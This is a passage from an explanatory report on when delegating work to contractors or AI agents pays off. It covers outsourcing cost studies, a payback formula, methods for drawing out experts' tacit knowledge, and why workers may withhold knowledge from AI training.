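The access systems required a lot of firm-specific knowledge, but handing them over cost less than that would suggest because two members of the provider's team, including its leader, had already worked on another of the firm's projects and knew how the firm's systems fitted together. Elsewhere, the provider lost this advantage when staff left. A manager on the billing project described one key person at the provider who "obtained valuable knowledge and was gone for good". After such departures, the firm's employees had to explain the same things to a newcomer.

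Dibbern and colleagues found that most of these costs arose without any sign of dishonesty by the providers. The providers' employees were generally well motivated but did not understand the firm's business well enough. This makes the result more relevant to AI agents, which also lack company-specific knowledge, though the costs may not be the same size.

The evidence comes from one firm, and the researchers deliberately chose some projects with high extra costs and some with low ones, so the study cannot show how common either kind is. Because the firm kept no consistent record of the hours its staff spent on the projects, the researchers had to rely on interviews and broad ratings. One project manager said of the original business case that "nobody is doing the tracking". Without such records, a firm could easily believe that a project was saving money when it was not.

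In *Failing to Estimate the Costs of Offshoring*, Larsen (2016) surveyed managers at Danish and Swedish companies about their company's most recent offshoring move and got complete answers for 224 moves. Setting up the activity abroad cost more than expected in 27.6% of cases, about what the company expected in 60.3%, and less in 12.1%. These results look better than those in the studies Aron and Singh cite, in which half the companies failed to get the financial benefits they expected. But a move can stay within its budget and still save little, and some of Larsen's managers may have left their own staff's time out of the costs, as the German firm did.

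Larsen found that the more costs exceeded expectations, the worse managers rated the activity's performance after the move. Adding the cost error to his statistical model raised the share of the variation in ratings it explained from 17.8% to 24.3%. The association was weaker for modular work and stronger for work that relied on continual communication. Larsen argues that unexpected costs distract managers and divert resources from the activity. That is plausible, but his performance score includes ratings of cost and profitability, so a move that went over budget would tend to score worse anyway. Also, most of the moves involved manufacturing, and only 22.6% were services.

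If unwritten knowledge is hard to transfer, companies that have already written down their processes should find outsourcing easier. *Organizational Learning and Capabilities for Onshore and Offshore Business Process Outsourcing* (Whitaker, Mithas and Krishnan, 2011) tested this with a 2004 survey of 255 American companies. It scored each company on whether it had defined its business processes and whether it had modelled them with software. Companies with higher scores were more likely to outsource business processes, at home and abroad.

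We cannot tell from the survey whether companies documented their processes before they decided to outsource, since a company that has decided to outsource has a good reason to document them. Whitaker and colleagues also measured whether companies used BPO, but not whether they benefited from it. They illustrate the argument with the health insurer Harvard Pilgrim, which analysed its processes in 2000 and sorted them into those to keep, share between divisions, automate or outsource. The analysis allowed it to tell contractors exactly what quality, cost, volume and speed it expected. It may also have helped the insurer see which processes to keep, and counting outsourcing contracts would not measure that benefit.

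### When a job repays the work of specifying it

A client can estimate whether a job is worth handing over with a simple formula:

Minutes saved per month = N × (own time − handover and checking time − rework share × rework time)

N is the number of cases a month, and "own time" is how long the client's staff take to do one case themselves. Handover and checking time applies to every case, while rework time applies only to the share that come back wrong.

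The accounts office handles 800 disputes a month (N = 800), and the clerk takes 12 minutes to settle each one. Suppose handing over a case and checking the result takes 3 minutes, and 10% of cases come back wrong. Each of these takes 20 minutes to put right, longer than doing the job from scratch, because the office may have to recover a payment. Rework then takes an average of 2 minutes per case, leaving a saving of 7 minutes. Over 800 cases, the office saves about 93 hours a month. If it spent 280 hours interviewing the clerk, writing the instructions and testing them, it would recover that time in 3 months.

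The result is very sensitive to the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Minutes saved per case | Hours saved per month | Months to recover 280 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 cases, 3 minutes of handover and checking, 10% rework | 7 | 93 | 3 |
| The same, but 6 minutes of handover and checking | 4 | 53 | 5 |
| The same as the first row, but 40% rework | 1 | 13 | 21 |
| The same as the first row, but only 80 cases | 7 | 9 | 30 |

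With 40% rework, the office would wait 21 months to recover its investment, and some of the instructions would probably be out of date by then. At 45%, it would save nothing. The last row shows why clients have usually codified high-volume work first, since the instructions take about as long to write for 80 cases as for 800.

The formula leaves out the recipient's price, which matters a lot for a human contractor. Suppose a contractor charges as much per case as the office pays its clerk for 4 minutes. In the first row, the saving falls from 7 minutes to 3, and the payback time rises from 3 months to 7. With 40% rework, the office loses the equivalent of 3 minutes on every case. The formula also leaves out errors that nobody catches, so an office could make its figures look better by checking less carefully.

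### What changes when production is cheap

With an AI agent, the recipient's price often becomes small enough to ignore. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which provides the best evidence on this, tested whether AI agents could complete 240 real freelance projects in fields including product design, architecture, game development and data analysis. Human professionals had charged an average of $632.60 per project, while the agents cost an average of $2.34 per attempt, less than half of one per cent as much. Nearly all of those attempts failed, and a stronger agent that works for longer may well cost more, but even at ten times the price it would cost far less than the professionals did.

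The index is the percentage of projects on which human evaluators judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's and acceptable to a reasonable client. In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 working at high effort.

The payback formula gives a rough estimate of what this improvement is worth to a client. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, and an evaluator needed an average of 11.4 minutes to judge the agent's version. If a failed attempt is worthless and the client then has to do the whole project itself, delegating the median project at a success rate of 2.5% would save an average of 6 minutes. The client would lose those minutes writing the brief. At a success rate of 41.3%, delegating it would save about 4.6 hours. This assumes that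 agents succeed as often on long projects as on short ones, which may be too optimistic.

A 59% failure rate would be disastrous for the accounts office, but the client here still benefits considerably. This is because an invoice takes only 12 minutes to settle and 20 to correct, while a freelance project takes many hours to do and a few minutes to reject. Cheap AI labour is therefore most useful for long jobs whose results a client can judge quickly.

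Checking may not stay this quick. Mazeika and colleagues observed that the agents' work often had glaring errors, such as an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes. They expected checking to take longer as the work improved. Their evaluators could also compare each attempt with a finished professional version, which an ordinary client doesn't have.

The projects in the index also come with unusually good specifications. Each has a written brief and a folder of input files, both supplied by the professional who had already done the job, so someone who knew how it had turned out decided what a newcomer needed to be told. The researchers reviewed this material and asked the professionals about anything unclear or missing.

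The researchers also left out open-ended jobs and work that requires teamwork or discussion with the client, and they told the agents not to ask questions. A score of 41.3% therefore shows how often an agent can do a self-contained job from an adequate brief. It doesn't show whether a typical client could write that brief, whether the agent would notice a gap and ask about it, or how well the agent would handle recurring work shaped by one company's habits. Alpha Corp.'s phone calls and the accounts office's disputes depend heavily on these things.

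Aron and Singh's two questions about codifying and measuring remain useful, but they apply somewhat differently to AI. A process that once required a qualified accountant may now be easier to delegate, because a model mainly needs the client's own rules. Measuring quality is no easier, since an agent might underwrite a thousand insurance policies in a day, but the insurer could still wait years to learn whether the agent chose the customers well.

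Low production costs do make it easier to find out whether delegation saves time before committing to a large project. The accounts office could write a short set of instructions, give an agent 50 disputes chosen at random from last month, and have the clerk check the results. At 3 minutes each, checking would take her two and a half hours, plus the time to correct any mistakes. If she found five errors, the true error rate would probably be between about 3% and 22%, well below the 45% at which delegation stops saving time. The office would then have much better grounds for spending 280 hours on a full specification.

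## Drawing the knowledge out of experts

If a trial batch suggests that a full specification is worth writing, somebody has to find out what the people who do the job know. The quickest way is to ask them, but experts tend to leave out a great deal when they describe their own work. The other methods are meant to recover what they omit, and take more of the expert's or an analyst's time.

### Asking for a description

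In a plain interview, the expert describes the job from memory and the interviewer writes it down. An hour with the accounts office's clerk would probably produce the usual order of work, the spending limits, the most troublesome suppliers and the one that always adds freight. Interviews capture this sort of knowledge well because it comes to mind easily. They are much worse at capturing decisions, which an experienced person may make too quickly to notice.

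According to a widely repeated figure, experts leave out about 70% of their decisions when they describe a complex task. Yates, Feldon and Clark state this as a general fact in *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*. Two studies that report similar figures are very small, and both are about emergency surgery.

For *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (2012), Clark, Pugh and colleagues asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert a femoral artery shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past an injury in the thigh. In this small study, four surgeons described the procedure from memory and omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps. Five others had visual aids and surgical instruments in front of them, which made their descriptions more complete. The researchers interviewed the tenth surgeon, chosen at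 random, using cognitive task analysis, a structured way of asking about decisions. That interview produced a significantly fuller and more accurate account than the other nine surgeons gave.

In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut through the front of the neck to open an airway. They compared what the experts said with a list of 46 steps.

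| Kind of step | Number on the list | Average share the experts omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 5 | 73% |
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 51% |

The experts explained how to perform an action only 13% of the time. The figure for decisions is an average over three people and five decisions. The researchers also built the list using cognitive task analysis, the method they were testing, so anything that only this method brings out counts as an omission. We can't estimate from either study what share an accounts clerk would leave out, but she would probably also describe her actions more fully than her decisions.

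### Watching the work

In a think-aloud session, the expert says what she is thinking as she does the job. She has a real case in front of her, so she doesn't need to remember what she normally does. This may be why the instruments helped the surgeons. If the clerk talked through ten disputes, which would take at least two hours, she might mention that she always opens a supplier's last few invoices before she looks at the order. She would probably have little to say when an invoice simply looks wrong to her. Talking may also change how she works, and ten disputes will include few rare ones.

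An observer can instead watch the clerk without interrupting, and note what she opens, whom she phones and when she stops. This catches habits she wouldn't think to mention and steps that happen outside the software, such as a quick word with the warehouse. But observation doesn't show her reasons. If she puts an invoice aside, the observer can't tell whether she suspects fraud or is leaving for lunch. *Development and application of a multi-modal task analysis to support intelligent tutoring* explains that researchers use cognitive task analysis particularly to capture decisions that nobody can observe directly.

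### Questioning experts about real decisions

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods. *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques* lists among them observation, think-aloud sessions, interviews with probing questions, and reviews of critical incidents. In an incident review, the expert recalls a specific difficult case, and the interviewer asks what she noticed, what else she considered and what would have changed her mind. "Tell me about the last dispute that took you more than an hour" is likely to get more out of the clerk than "How do you handle disputes?"

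The interviewer may also go through the job step by step. In the *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, interviewers ask the surgeon about each step of an operation. They ask for examples of the step done well and done badly, errors the surgeon has experienced or seen, and the skills the step requires.

In the cricothyrotomy study, this questioning raised the share of steps that experts described from 44% unprompted to 66%. Each expert still left out about a third, so a client who has several experts should consult more than one. In *Task analysis method for procedural training curriculum development*, researchers listed the steps for placing a central line, a tube into a large vein, by interviewing one expert and then surveying 13 people. The survey added no new steps, but it supplied most of the 39 decision points. A client could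 likewise get the sequence of steps from one person and then send the others a short list of questions about the decisions.

Under the surgical framework, a full analysis would involve more than 15 experts and take three to six months. That may be reasonable for an operation that many hospitals perform, but it is far too much for 800 invoice disputes a month, and the office has only one clerk to ask. The benefits for learners are also less certain than they look. Feldon and Stowe, in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, accept that training based on cognitive task analysis consistently beats experts' unaided explanations. But they point out that the earlier studies had also changed how the teaching was designed, so the better content may not explain all of the improvement.

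Questioning an expert changes what they produce, but may not make it more complete. In *BC Protocol*, Zou and Xu (2026) compared 20 pieces of reasoning about fiction that an expert produced in conversation with a questioner to 20 that the same expert wrote alone. Three AI models scored the conversations 4.80 for how natural the reasoning was, and the written pieces 1.30. The conversations had no significant advantage in completeness, and the written pieces packed in more information. Zou and Xu were themselves the expert and the questioner, so this is weak evidence.

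### Interviews run by AI

An AI interviewer would greatly reduce the work of questioning experts if it could ask the right questions. In *ReqElicitGym*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models interview simulated clients, played by another model, who wanted websites. Each of the 101 cases started with a brief request and a hidden list of further requirements, 632 across all cases. The client revealed a requirement only when the interviewer asked a relevant question.

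The best model drew out 32% of the hidden requirements in its interviews. The models did moderately well at finding out how a site should work and what it should contain, but they hardly ever discovered how the client wanted it to look. Letting them reason before each question made the interviews shorter but didn't reliably uncover more requirements.

Jin and colleagues published these results in February 2026, and newer models may well do better. A real client would often volunteer something, although the simulated one behaved much like the real people in 33 earlier interviews. But the test was too easy in one way, because the simulated client had a complete list of what it wanted, which no clerk has. The interviewers only had to draw out knowledge that the client could already state.

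Researchers are trying to improve how AI interviewers choose their questions. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) gives the model structured experience from interviewing. *Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs* (2026) describes an interviewer that adapts its questions to how much each employee seems to know.

### Comparing cases

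People often find it easier to say how two things differ than to describe either of them. The American psychologist George Kelly based the repertory grid on this in the 1950s. The interviewer picks three examples and asks how two of them are alike and different from the third. The expert then rates all the other examples on that distinction, and the interviewer picks another three.

If the clerk is shown three suppliers, she might say that two will correct a mistake if she e-mails, but the third responds only to a phone call. No questionnaire would have included that distinction, and she might never have mentioned it unprompted. A grid is good at bringing out the distinctions an expert uses, but it doesn't show what she does about them.

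Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, propose comparing a case where a rule worked with one where it failed. They call the method O-I-B-A-R, after its five stages:

- OPEN states a judgment that could turn out to be wrong, such as that staff should sympathise with an upset customer before discussing a solution.
- IS records the conditions in which this works.
- BUT records a real failure. In their example, a customer who wanted to know the size of the refund became angrier with each expression of sympathy.
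- ACTION applies the rule as it now stands to a new case.
- RESULT records what happened, which may confirm the rule, move its limits or reveal a factor that nobody had considered.

The important step comes between IS and BUT, when the expert looks for the one thing that made the difference, which here was whether the customer wanted sympathy or a remedy. The recipient can then ask that question in every new case. It also improves the instructions for when to involve a person. The vague "pass on complex cases" can become "pass on the case if you can't tell what the customer wants", so the person knows what to find out.

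The invoice clerk is right to pay one supplier freight on top of the order, but suppose she once did the same for another and overpaid. Comparing the two cases might show that the second supplier's prices already included delivery. The office could then tell the recipient to check whether the agreed price includes delivery. Unlike a list of suppliers that add freight, this instruction also works for suppliers that nobody has dealt with yet.

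Li and Zhao acknowledge that contrasting cases is an old idea, and they have not yet tested their version. The method depends on someone remembering the failure, and two real cases usually differ in more than one way.

### Working back from records of past work

All of these methods need an expert who is available and can say something useful. Records of her work show what she did even if she can't explain it, and an AI model can read far more of them than an analyst could. The best test so far of turning records into written advice is *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, by Cho and colleagues.

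The researchers used records of online maths tutoring for children in the first to fifth grades. Each record ended with a child's mistake, a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given. They gave 320 of these records to GPT-4o and asked it to extract how the experts think. It wrote eight steps, including acknowledging the child's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging another attempt. For comparison, the researchers used three steps that an earlier study had developed by interviewing four expert tutors: infer the type of error, choose a strategy and identify the intention behind it.

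In the first experiment, GPT-4o used each set of steps to reply to 122 new mistakes. GPT-4o also scored the replies from 0 to 10 on usefulness, caring and how human they sounded. On average, replies based on the steps from the records scored 0.246 points higher than those based on the experts' own steps, and 0.716 points higher than those written without guidance.

The second experiment split 456 people who had never tutored maths into five groups. Each person wrote replies to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies for usefulness and caring, and the scores showed how far the novices fell short of the experts.

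| Guidance the novices received | Average lead of the experts, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.843 |
| Steps the model wrote without seeing any records | 0.482 |
| Steps the model wrote from the records, limited to three | 0.463 |
| The experts' own three steps | 0.429 |
| Steps the model wrote from the records, with no limit | −0.088 |

The unlimited steps from the records narrowed the gap by 0.517 points more than the experts' own steps did. The novices who used the unlimited steps scored about as well as the experts.

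Part of the benefit of the model's steps may have come from making one familiar piece of advice easy to follow, rather than from discovering what experts could not say. Most of their advantage over the experts' steps was in the scores for caring, where the novices' gap shrank by a further 0.818 points. The difference in usefulness was not statistically significant in either experiment. The model's second step was to begin by acknowledging the child's effort, and about 60% of the novices' replies opened with something like "Good try". In the experts' version, encouragement was one option in a long list. When the researchers gave GPT-4o general tutoring tips from university websites instead, its replies scored about as well overall, although they were less useful than those based on the records.

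Another limitation is that GPT-4o did the scoring. Eight experienced tutors ranked a sample of 40 replies, and their rankings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's overall (a correlation of 0.71) but less well on usefulness (0.54). Nobody measured whether children learned more. The main results of the first experiment held when a different model did the scoring and when the whole procedure was repeated with two newer Claude models. But with Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, the experts' own steps worked better.

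The study covers only one task, and its records were unusually helpful because they showed how a novice and an expert responded to the same mistake. The accounts office's records show only what one clerk did.

### Training a model on the best workers' conversations

A firm can also skip the written advice and train a model directly on its records. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied a large American software company that did this for customer support. Its 5,172 support workers, most of them in the Philippines and some employed by outsourcing firms, answered small businesses' questions by text chat. The AI tool, built on GPT-3, had learned from past chats labelled by outcome, and its developer gave extra weight to chats by top performers. The tool suggested replies, which the workers could use, edit or ignore.

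The company introduced the tool mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. Only two people trained the staff to use it, so members of the same team got access at different times. This let the researchers compare each worker's improvement with that of colleagues who did not have the tool. They had data on 3 million chats, and 1,636 workers got access.

Workers with the tool resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more, and workers with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as those with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most skilled fifth resolved no more problems than before, and the quality of their work declined slightly. (The 2023 draft reported gains of 14% on average and 34% for novices.)

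Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the tool spread the best workers' habits to everyone else. Weaker workers' messages became more similar to those of stronger workers, which supports this view. Workers who had followed the suggestions closely also stayed faster when the tool broke down, which suggests they had learned something, though the data on breakdowns are noisy. The study can't separate the effect of the top performers' habits from that of the other help the tool gave, such as fluent English and links to the right technical documents. The method also produces no instructions for a manager to read or correct.

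A randomised experiment has since also found that the weakest workers gain most. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave randomly chosen support workers at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. Chats became shorter and ratings rose, but customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. Among the top fifth of workers, ratings fell and more customers came back. These workers used the suggestions less than others did, so Ni and colleagues doubt that overreliance was the problem. They think the tool interrupted the way these workers juggled several chats at once. A client that turns its experts' habits into instructions should therefore be slow to impose them on the experts.

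### What 50 settled disputes show

The accounts office can do something similar on a small scale. Suppose it interviews the clerk, writes down her rules, and checks them against 50 randomly chosen disputes from last month. Her rules explain 31. An analyst or an AI model sorts the other 19 and takes them back to her.

| What the records show | Disputes | What the clerk says when asked |
|---|---|---|
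| She paid slightly more than the order, with no query | 8 | A difference under $15 isn't worth a phone call |
| She waited two weeks, then paid a lower amount | 5 | That supplier always sends a credit note late |
| She charged a different department from the one on the order | 4 | One buyer keeps using an old code |
| She paid a higher price, with no explanation | 2 | She phoned the buyer, who had agreed to it |

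She had mentioned none of this in the interview, yet she could explain all of it immediately when she saw the cases. Records and interviews work well together because an interviewer can use the records to find what the clerk left out, then ask her for the reasons.

Reviewing 50 cases won't reveal everything. If a practice affects 40 of the month's 800 disputes, a random sample of 50 has only about a 7% chance of missing it, but if it affects 8, the chance is about 60%. The office should therefore ask the clerk separately about rare and expensive cases.

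### When records mislead

The simplest problem appears in the two disputes she settled by phone, where the records show the higher price and the payment but not the call. A model with only the records might infer that this supplier is allowed to raise its prices whenever it likes.

Records also capture bad habits as well as good ones. At the rate in the sample, the clerk approves about 128 small overcharges a month, which cost the office up to $1,920 and save her perhaps 25 hours. That may be a reasonable trade-off, or a supplier may be overcharging deliberately because it has noticed that nobody questions an extra $14. Someone with authority over the money has to decide whether the instructions should include this habit.

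The software company could tell good work from bad because it knew which chats had solved the customer's problem and had thousands of workers to compare. The office has one clerk, and its ledger doesn't show whether she settled a dispute correctly. Unless a supplier complained or an auditor found the error, a model would learn from her mistakes as well as her correct decisions.

Old records can also contain outdated practices. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that a model may promote these where products or conditions change quickly. They also found that the best workers followed the tool's suggestions more over time, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their chats. Later versions of such a tool would then have less original work by experts to learn from. The office would have the same problem if it let an agent settle its disputes for a year and then used that year's records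 to improve the agent's instructions.

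## Why experts withhold what they know

Interviews and case comparisons only work well if the expert wants to help, and the accounts office's clerk has good reasons not to. She spends 160 hours a month on disputed invoices. If she explains that work well enough to hand it over, she would lose about 93 of those hours under the more favourable assumptions used earlier. Even if she keeps her job, the office will need her less, which weakens her position the next time she asks for a raise.

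A clerk who checks invoices could hold back what she knows without anyone noticing. *Knowledge Hiding in Organizations* (Connelly et al., 2012) describes three ways people do this. They give an incomplete answer or promise one later, they pretend not to know, or they give a reason why they can't say. If the clerk says she can't explain why an invoice looks wrong, her knowledge may really be tacit, or she may be protecting her job, and an interviewer would have trouble telling which.

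### Training a replacement

The conflict is plainest when an employer asks people to train their own replacements. In October 2014, Disney told about 250 technology workers in Florida that it would lay them off, as Julia Preston reported in The New York Times the following June. Some had to spend their last three months training their successors, whom an Indian outsourcing firm had brought to the United States on temporary visas. Cases like this show that employers can get departing staff to hold training sessions, but reveal little about how much the staff left out.

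With AI, the replacement may be a copy of the worker's own methods. *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes COLLEAGUE.SKILL, a system that Zhou, Liu and colleagues introduced in 2026, which turns a person's workplace materials into an agent skill containing their practices and rules of thumb. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Chinese companies are building "digital employees" from their workers' decisions and personality traits. One former video editor, Li Yao, discovered after resigning that her old employer was using an AI clone of her voice in its advertisements without her consent.

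Some workers have responded by building tools. Deng Xiaoxian, a developer with a legal background, wrote one that "washes" documents before an employee hands them over for AI training. It replaces the important insights with "correct but useless nonsense" and keeps a private copy of the original. According to Global Neighbours, the tool drew more than 4 million views within four days. The views suggest a lot of interest, but they don't measure how many people have given their employer a washed document.

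### What workers do when they learn about AI training

*Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) tested whether workers become less willing to share what they know when they learn that it could train AI. The participants were 1,039 full-time US workers recruited through the survey platform Prolific. In areas such as dealing with clients and managing projects, more than 80% said they had expertise missing from their employer's documents, and at least 40% said they had "a lot".

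The researchers then randomly assigned each worker to watch one of two videos, both about two minutes long. Both described what AI can do at work, but only one explained that employers can use records of people's work, such as recorded calls and keystrokes, to train AI to do the same tasks. Afterwards, the workers said how willing they would be to share various things with their employer.

| What the employer might ask for | Unwilling after the ordinary video | Unwilling after the video about work records |
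|---|---|---|
| A recorded demonstration of their skills | 12.2% | 14.7% |
| Detailed documentation of their work | 9.7% | 14.0% |
| Additional monitoring | 19.5% | 24.2% |
| Work-related personal messages | 18.2% | 23.9% |
| Prompts from their personal AI accounts | 17.9% | 24.0% |

On average, unwillingness rose by about a third, from 12.8% to 17.2%. The difference for documentation was statistically significant on its own, but the others were weaker. People who saw the video about work records were somewhat more likely to say they would avoid monitored systems, but hardly more likely to say they would work more slowly or less well.

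These are stated intentions, and most workers said they would still share, even just after hearing how it might hurt them. For a more realistic test, the researchers asked workers for permission to use their answers to train an AI that answers surveys, which could compete with them for paid survey work. The share who agreed fell only slightly, from 94.9% to 92.0%.

A newer draft, dated 30 March 2026, reports a much larger effect when money was at stake. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, researchers offered 971 Prolific workers a $10 bonus for their past survey data. Of those who had seen a video explaining that such data could train AI, 41% refused, compared with 25% of the control group.

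The second version is better evidence because refusing cost people $10. Oddly, though, 95% of the control group gave their answers away in the first version, while only 75% would sell past data for $10 in the second. The two versions probably presented the choice differently, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Survey answers are also much less valuable to most people than the skills they earn a living from.

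### A model of why withholding pays

Cullen and colleagues also built a mathematical model of the conflict. It has one firm, several workers and two periods, which can be thought of as this year and next. In the first year, workers do their jobs, and their work leaves records that train an AI. In the second, the firm can use the AI for any job it leaves unfilled. This changes what a worker can bargain for:

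Second-year wage = worker's bargaining share × (what she produces − what the AI would produce without her)

If the AI would produce more than she does, her wage falls to zero.

Suppose a worker produces work worth 100 a year and bargains for half of it. Without AI, she earns 50 each year. If she reveals everything she knows, the firm can train an AI that produces 60 without her. Employing her in the second year then adds only 40, so she earns 20. If she reveals half of what she knows, the AI produces only 30, and she earns 35. Her first-year wage doesn't depend on how much she reveals, so withholding half gains her 15, less the trouble of hiding it.

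When a worker withholds knowledge, the firm gets a worse AI and also less work in the first year, because in the model, using knowledge on the job and revealing it are the same thing. The firm expects this and pays her less from the start. If hiding knowledge costs nothing, every worker in the model hides all of it, and both the firm and the workers end up worse off than if the AI did not exist.

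One remedy is to let each worker own her records and sell them to the firm. In the model, this stops workers from withholding what they know, because they can charge for what they reveal, but it may not pay them much. It was the most popular of three policies the researchers put to workers. About 64% liked it according to the draft's chart (70% according to its text), while about 46% liked joint ownership and a similar share liked a ban on using work data for AI.

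Suppose three workers have identical knowledge, and an AI trained on one worker's records is as good as one trained on all three workers' records. If one worker refuses to sell her records, the firm can train the same AI on the others', so hers are worth nothing to it. The same is true for each worker, and each one's willingness to sell lowers the others' wages.

Joint ownership fixes this because the workers refuse together or not at all. If they refuse, the firm has no AI and no staff, so they can bargain for half of everything it produces. The table below applies the model to the three workers, assuming they reveal everything they know.

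| Who controls the records | Second-year wage if the AI produces 60 | Second-year wage if the AI produces 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because there is no AI | 50 | 50 |
| The firm | 20 | 0 |
| Each worker separately | 20 | 0 |
| The workers jointly | 50 | 60 |

Joint ownership makes the workers better off than they would be without AI only if the AI can outperform at least one of them. Otherwise, joint ownership only keeps their wages from falling.

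### How much depends on the assumptions

The case against individual ownership assumes that workers' records can substitute for one another. That is reasonable for a call centre where hundreds of people answer the same questions, but not for the accounts office, which has only one clerk. If she refused to sell her records, the office would have no others to use, so in the model individual ownership would protect her as well as joint ownership would. The same reasoning suggests that clients should expect the most withholding from people whose knowledge nobody shares, because a worker whose colleagues have already taught the AI the same things has little left to protect.

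The case for joint ownership depends on the firm being unable to get similar knowledge elsewhere. If it could buy another company's records, or if a general-purpose AI model could already do the job, a joint refusal would be a much weaker threat. Cullen and colleagues' model also leaves out disagreements among the workers, although they acknowledge that skilled workers may object to sharing the proceeds equally with others whose data are worth less.

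Two other assumptions make AI look worse for workers than it may be. The model assumes that workers cannot change employers, so their wages can fall to zero, but a good payroll officer can usually find another job. It also assumes that AI never helps a skilled worker do more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study of customer support partly supports this second assumption, since the most skilled workers became no faster, but the least skilled gained a lot. Some workers may therefore benefit from a tool that their colleagues helped to train.

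Finally, the firm can't commit in the first year to what it will pay in the second. If it could make a binding promise about jobs and wages, experts would lose much of their reason to withhold what they know.

### Sharing with people and sharing with AI

Employees who teach their colleagues have always risked making themselves less necessary. Song and colleagues tested whether employees are more reluctant to share what they know when the recipient is an AI. In June and July 2026, 61 professionals in management, sales, human resources and marketing each spent about half an hour on a simulated task from their own field. The salespeople, for example, negotiated with a customer who wanted a bigger discount than they were allowed to approve.

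Each participant wrote a response, explained the reasoning behind it and discussed it with two simulated coworkers. An AI model then drew about 15 points of knowledge from this material, and the participant could correct or delete any of them. Finally, participants decided whether to let an organisation reuse the material. The researchers had told a randomly chosen half of them that the users would be other professionals, and the other half that the users would be AI systems.

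Thirty of 31 participants (96.8%) agreed when the users were people, and 23 of 30 (76.7%) agreed when the users were AI systems. The researchers also asked about contributing to what they described as a real public repository, and 90.3% agreed when the users were people, compared with 60.0% when they were AI systems.

In the organisational scenario, participants who agreed to AI reuse released their written responses and their reasoning 87% of the time, but their conversations only 65%. The figures were similar when the users were people. Participants explained that conversations could expose private matters, such as feedback about an employee, or mislead someone who didn't know the context. In the public repository, only 43.3% of all participants in the AI group released their reasoning, compared with 83.9% of those sharing with people. Withheld reasoning is a problem for a client because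 finished work usually doesn't show it.

Participants in the AI group said they would be especially willing to contribute if they received credit when somebody reused their knowledge, and if they could correct, restrict or withdraw it later. They rated these conditions 6.07 and 6.03 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.97 and 5.26 in the other group. Some wanted to remain anonymous, however, so a client shouldn't assume that credit means publishing a name. Payment and protection against replacement also appealed to participants, but to a similar degree in both groups.

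The sample is small, and the organisational result depends on seven refusals in one group and one in the other. The participants were also sharing with strangers half an hour's work on an invented case, so nobody's job was at risk. People may well be more reluctant when an employer asks about their real work, or they may feel unable to refuse.

### Recording people instead of asking them

An employer can record how people work instead of asking them. In April 2026, Meta announced the Model Capability Initiative, a tool that would log employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to train its AI models. The company argued that "our models need real examples of how people actually use" computers. More than 1,500 people signed a worker petition against the programme. By early June, Meta was letting staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption (Toohey, *Meta backs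 off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*, 2026).

Later that month, Meta paused the programme after sensitive data became visible to the whole company, according to Washenko's *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (2026). In mid-September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) again reported the programme as suspended, citing both the protests and the leak.

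Recording makes it harder for people to withhold routine steps, but like other records of past work, it leaves out the reasons for them. The office would still have to ask the clerk for those reasons, and she might be less willing to explain them after months of surveillance.

### What a client can do

Sarah O'Connor argues in her Straits Times column that this need for active cooperation gives experienced workers more leverage than they may expect. She cites Ford, which rehired veteran engineers to help improve underperforming automated quality systems. A client therefore has to give these workers a reason to cooperate, but there is little direct evidence about which reasons work.

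The largest test so far, registered by Cullen and Perez-Truglia (2026) in *Creating AI Coworkers*, is under way at a large consulting firm. The firm is inviting about 5,000 employees to create AI agents trained on their own knowledge. Employees on half of the firm's roughly 300 teams can earn recognition and promotion opportunities for doing so, as well as intellectual property that they can take with them if they leave. The other teams are not offered these incentives.

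Separately, the firm tells some employees that it may combine similar agents and split the credit, and others that their agents will compete. Employees also say whether their decision would depend on how many similar colleagues take part. This is relevant to the model's prediction that people withhold less once others have shared the same knowledge.

The registry entry lists the trial as ongoing, with an end date of July 2027, and gives no results. The trial offers recognition, promotion and portable rights together, so it can't show which of them persuades people. Its main measure is whether employees sign up, but someone could sign up and then teach the agent very little.

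Paying experts is a simpler approach. The $10 experiment suggests that many people will accept a small sum and a substantial minority will not, at least for survey data. A client could pay for useful knowledge instead of attendance at an interview. For example, the accounts office could test the clerk's instructions on past disputes and pay her according to how many they settle correctly. This would weaken the model's assumption that a firm can't tie pay to what someone reveals. It would also expose a washed document, because correct but useless instructions settle very few disputes. A low score would not prove bad faith, though, since even a helpful expert forgets a lot.

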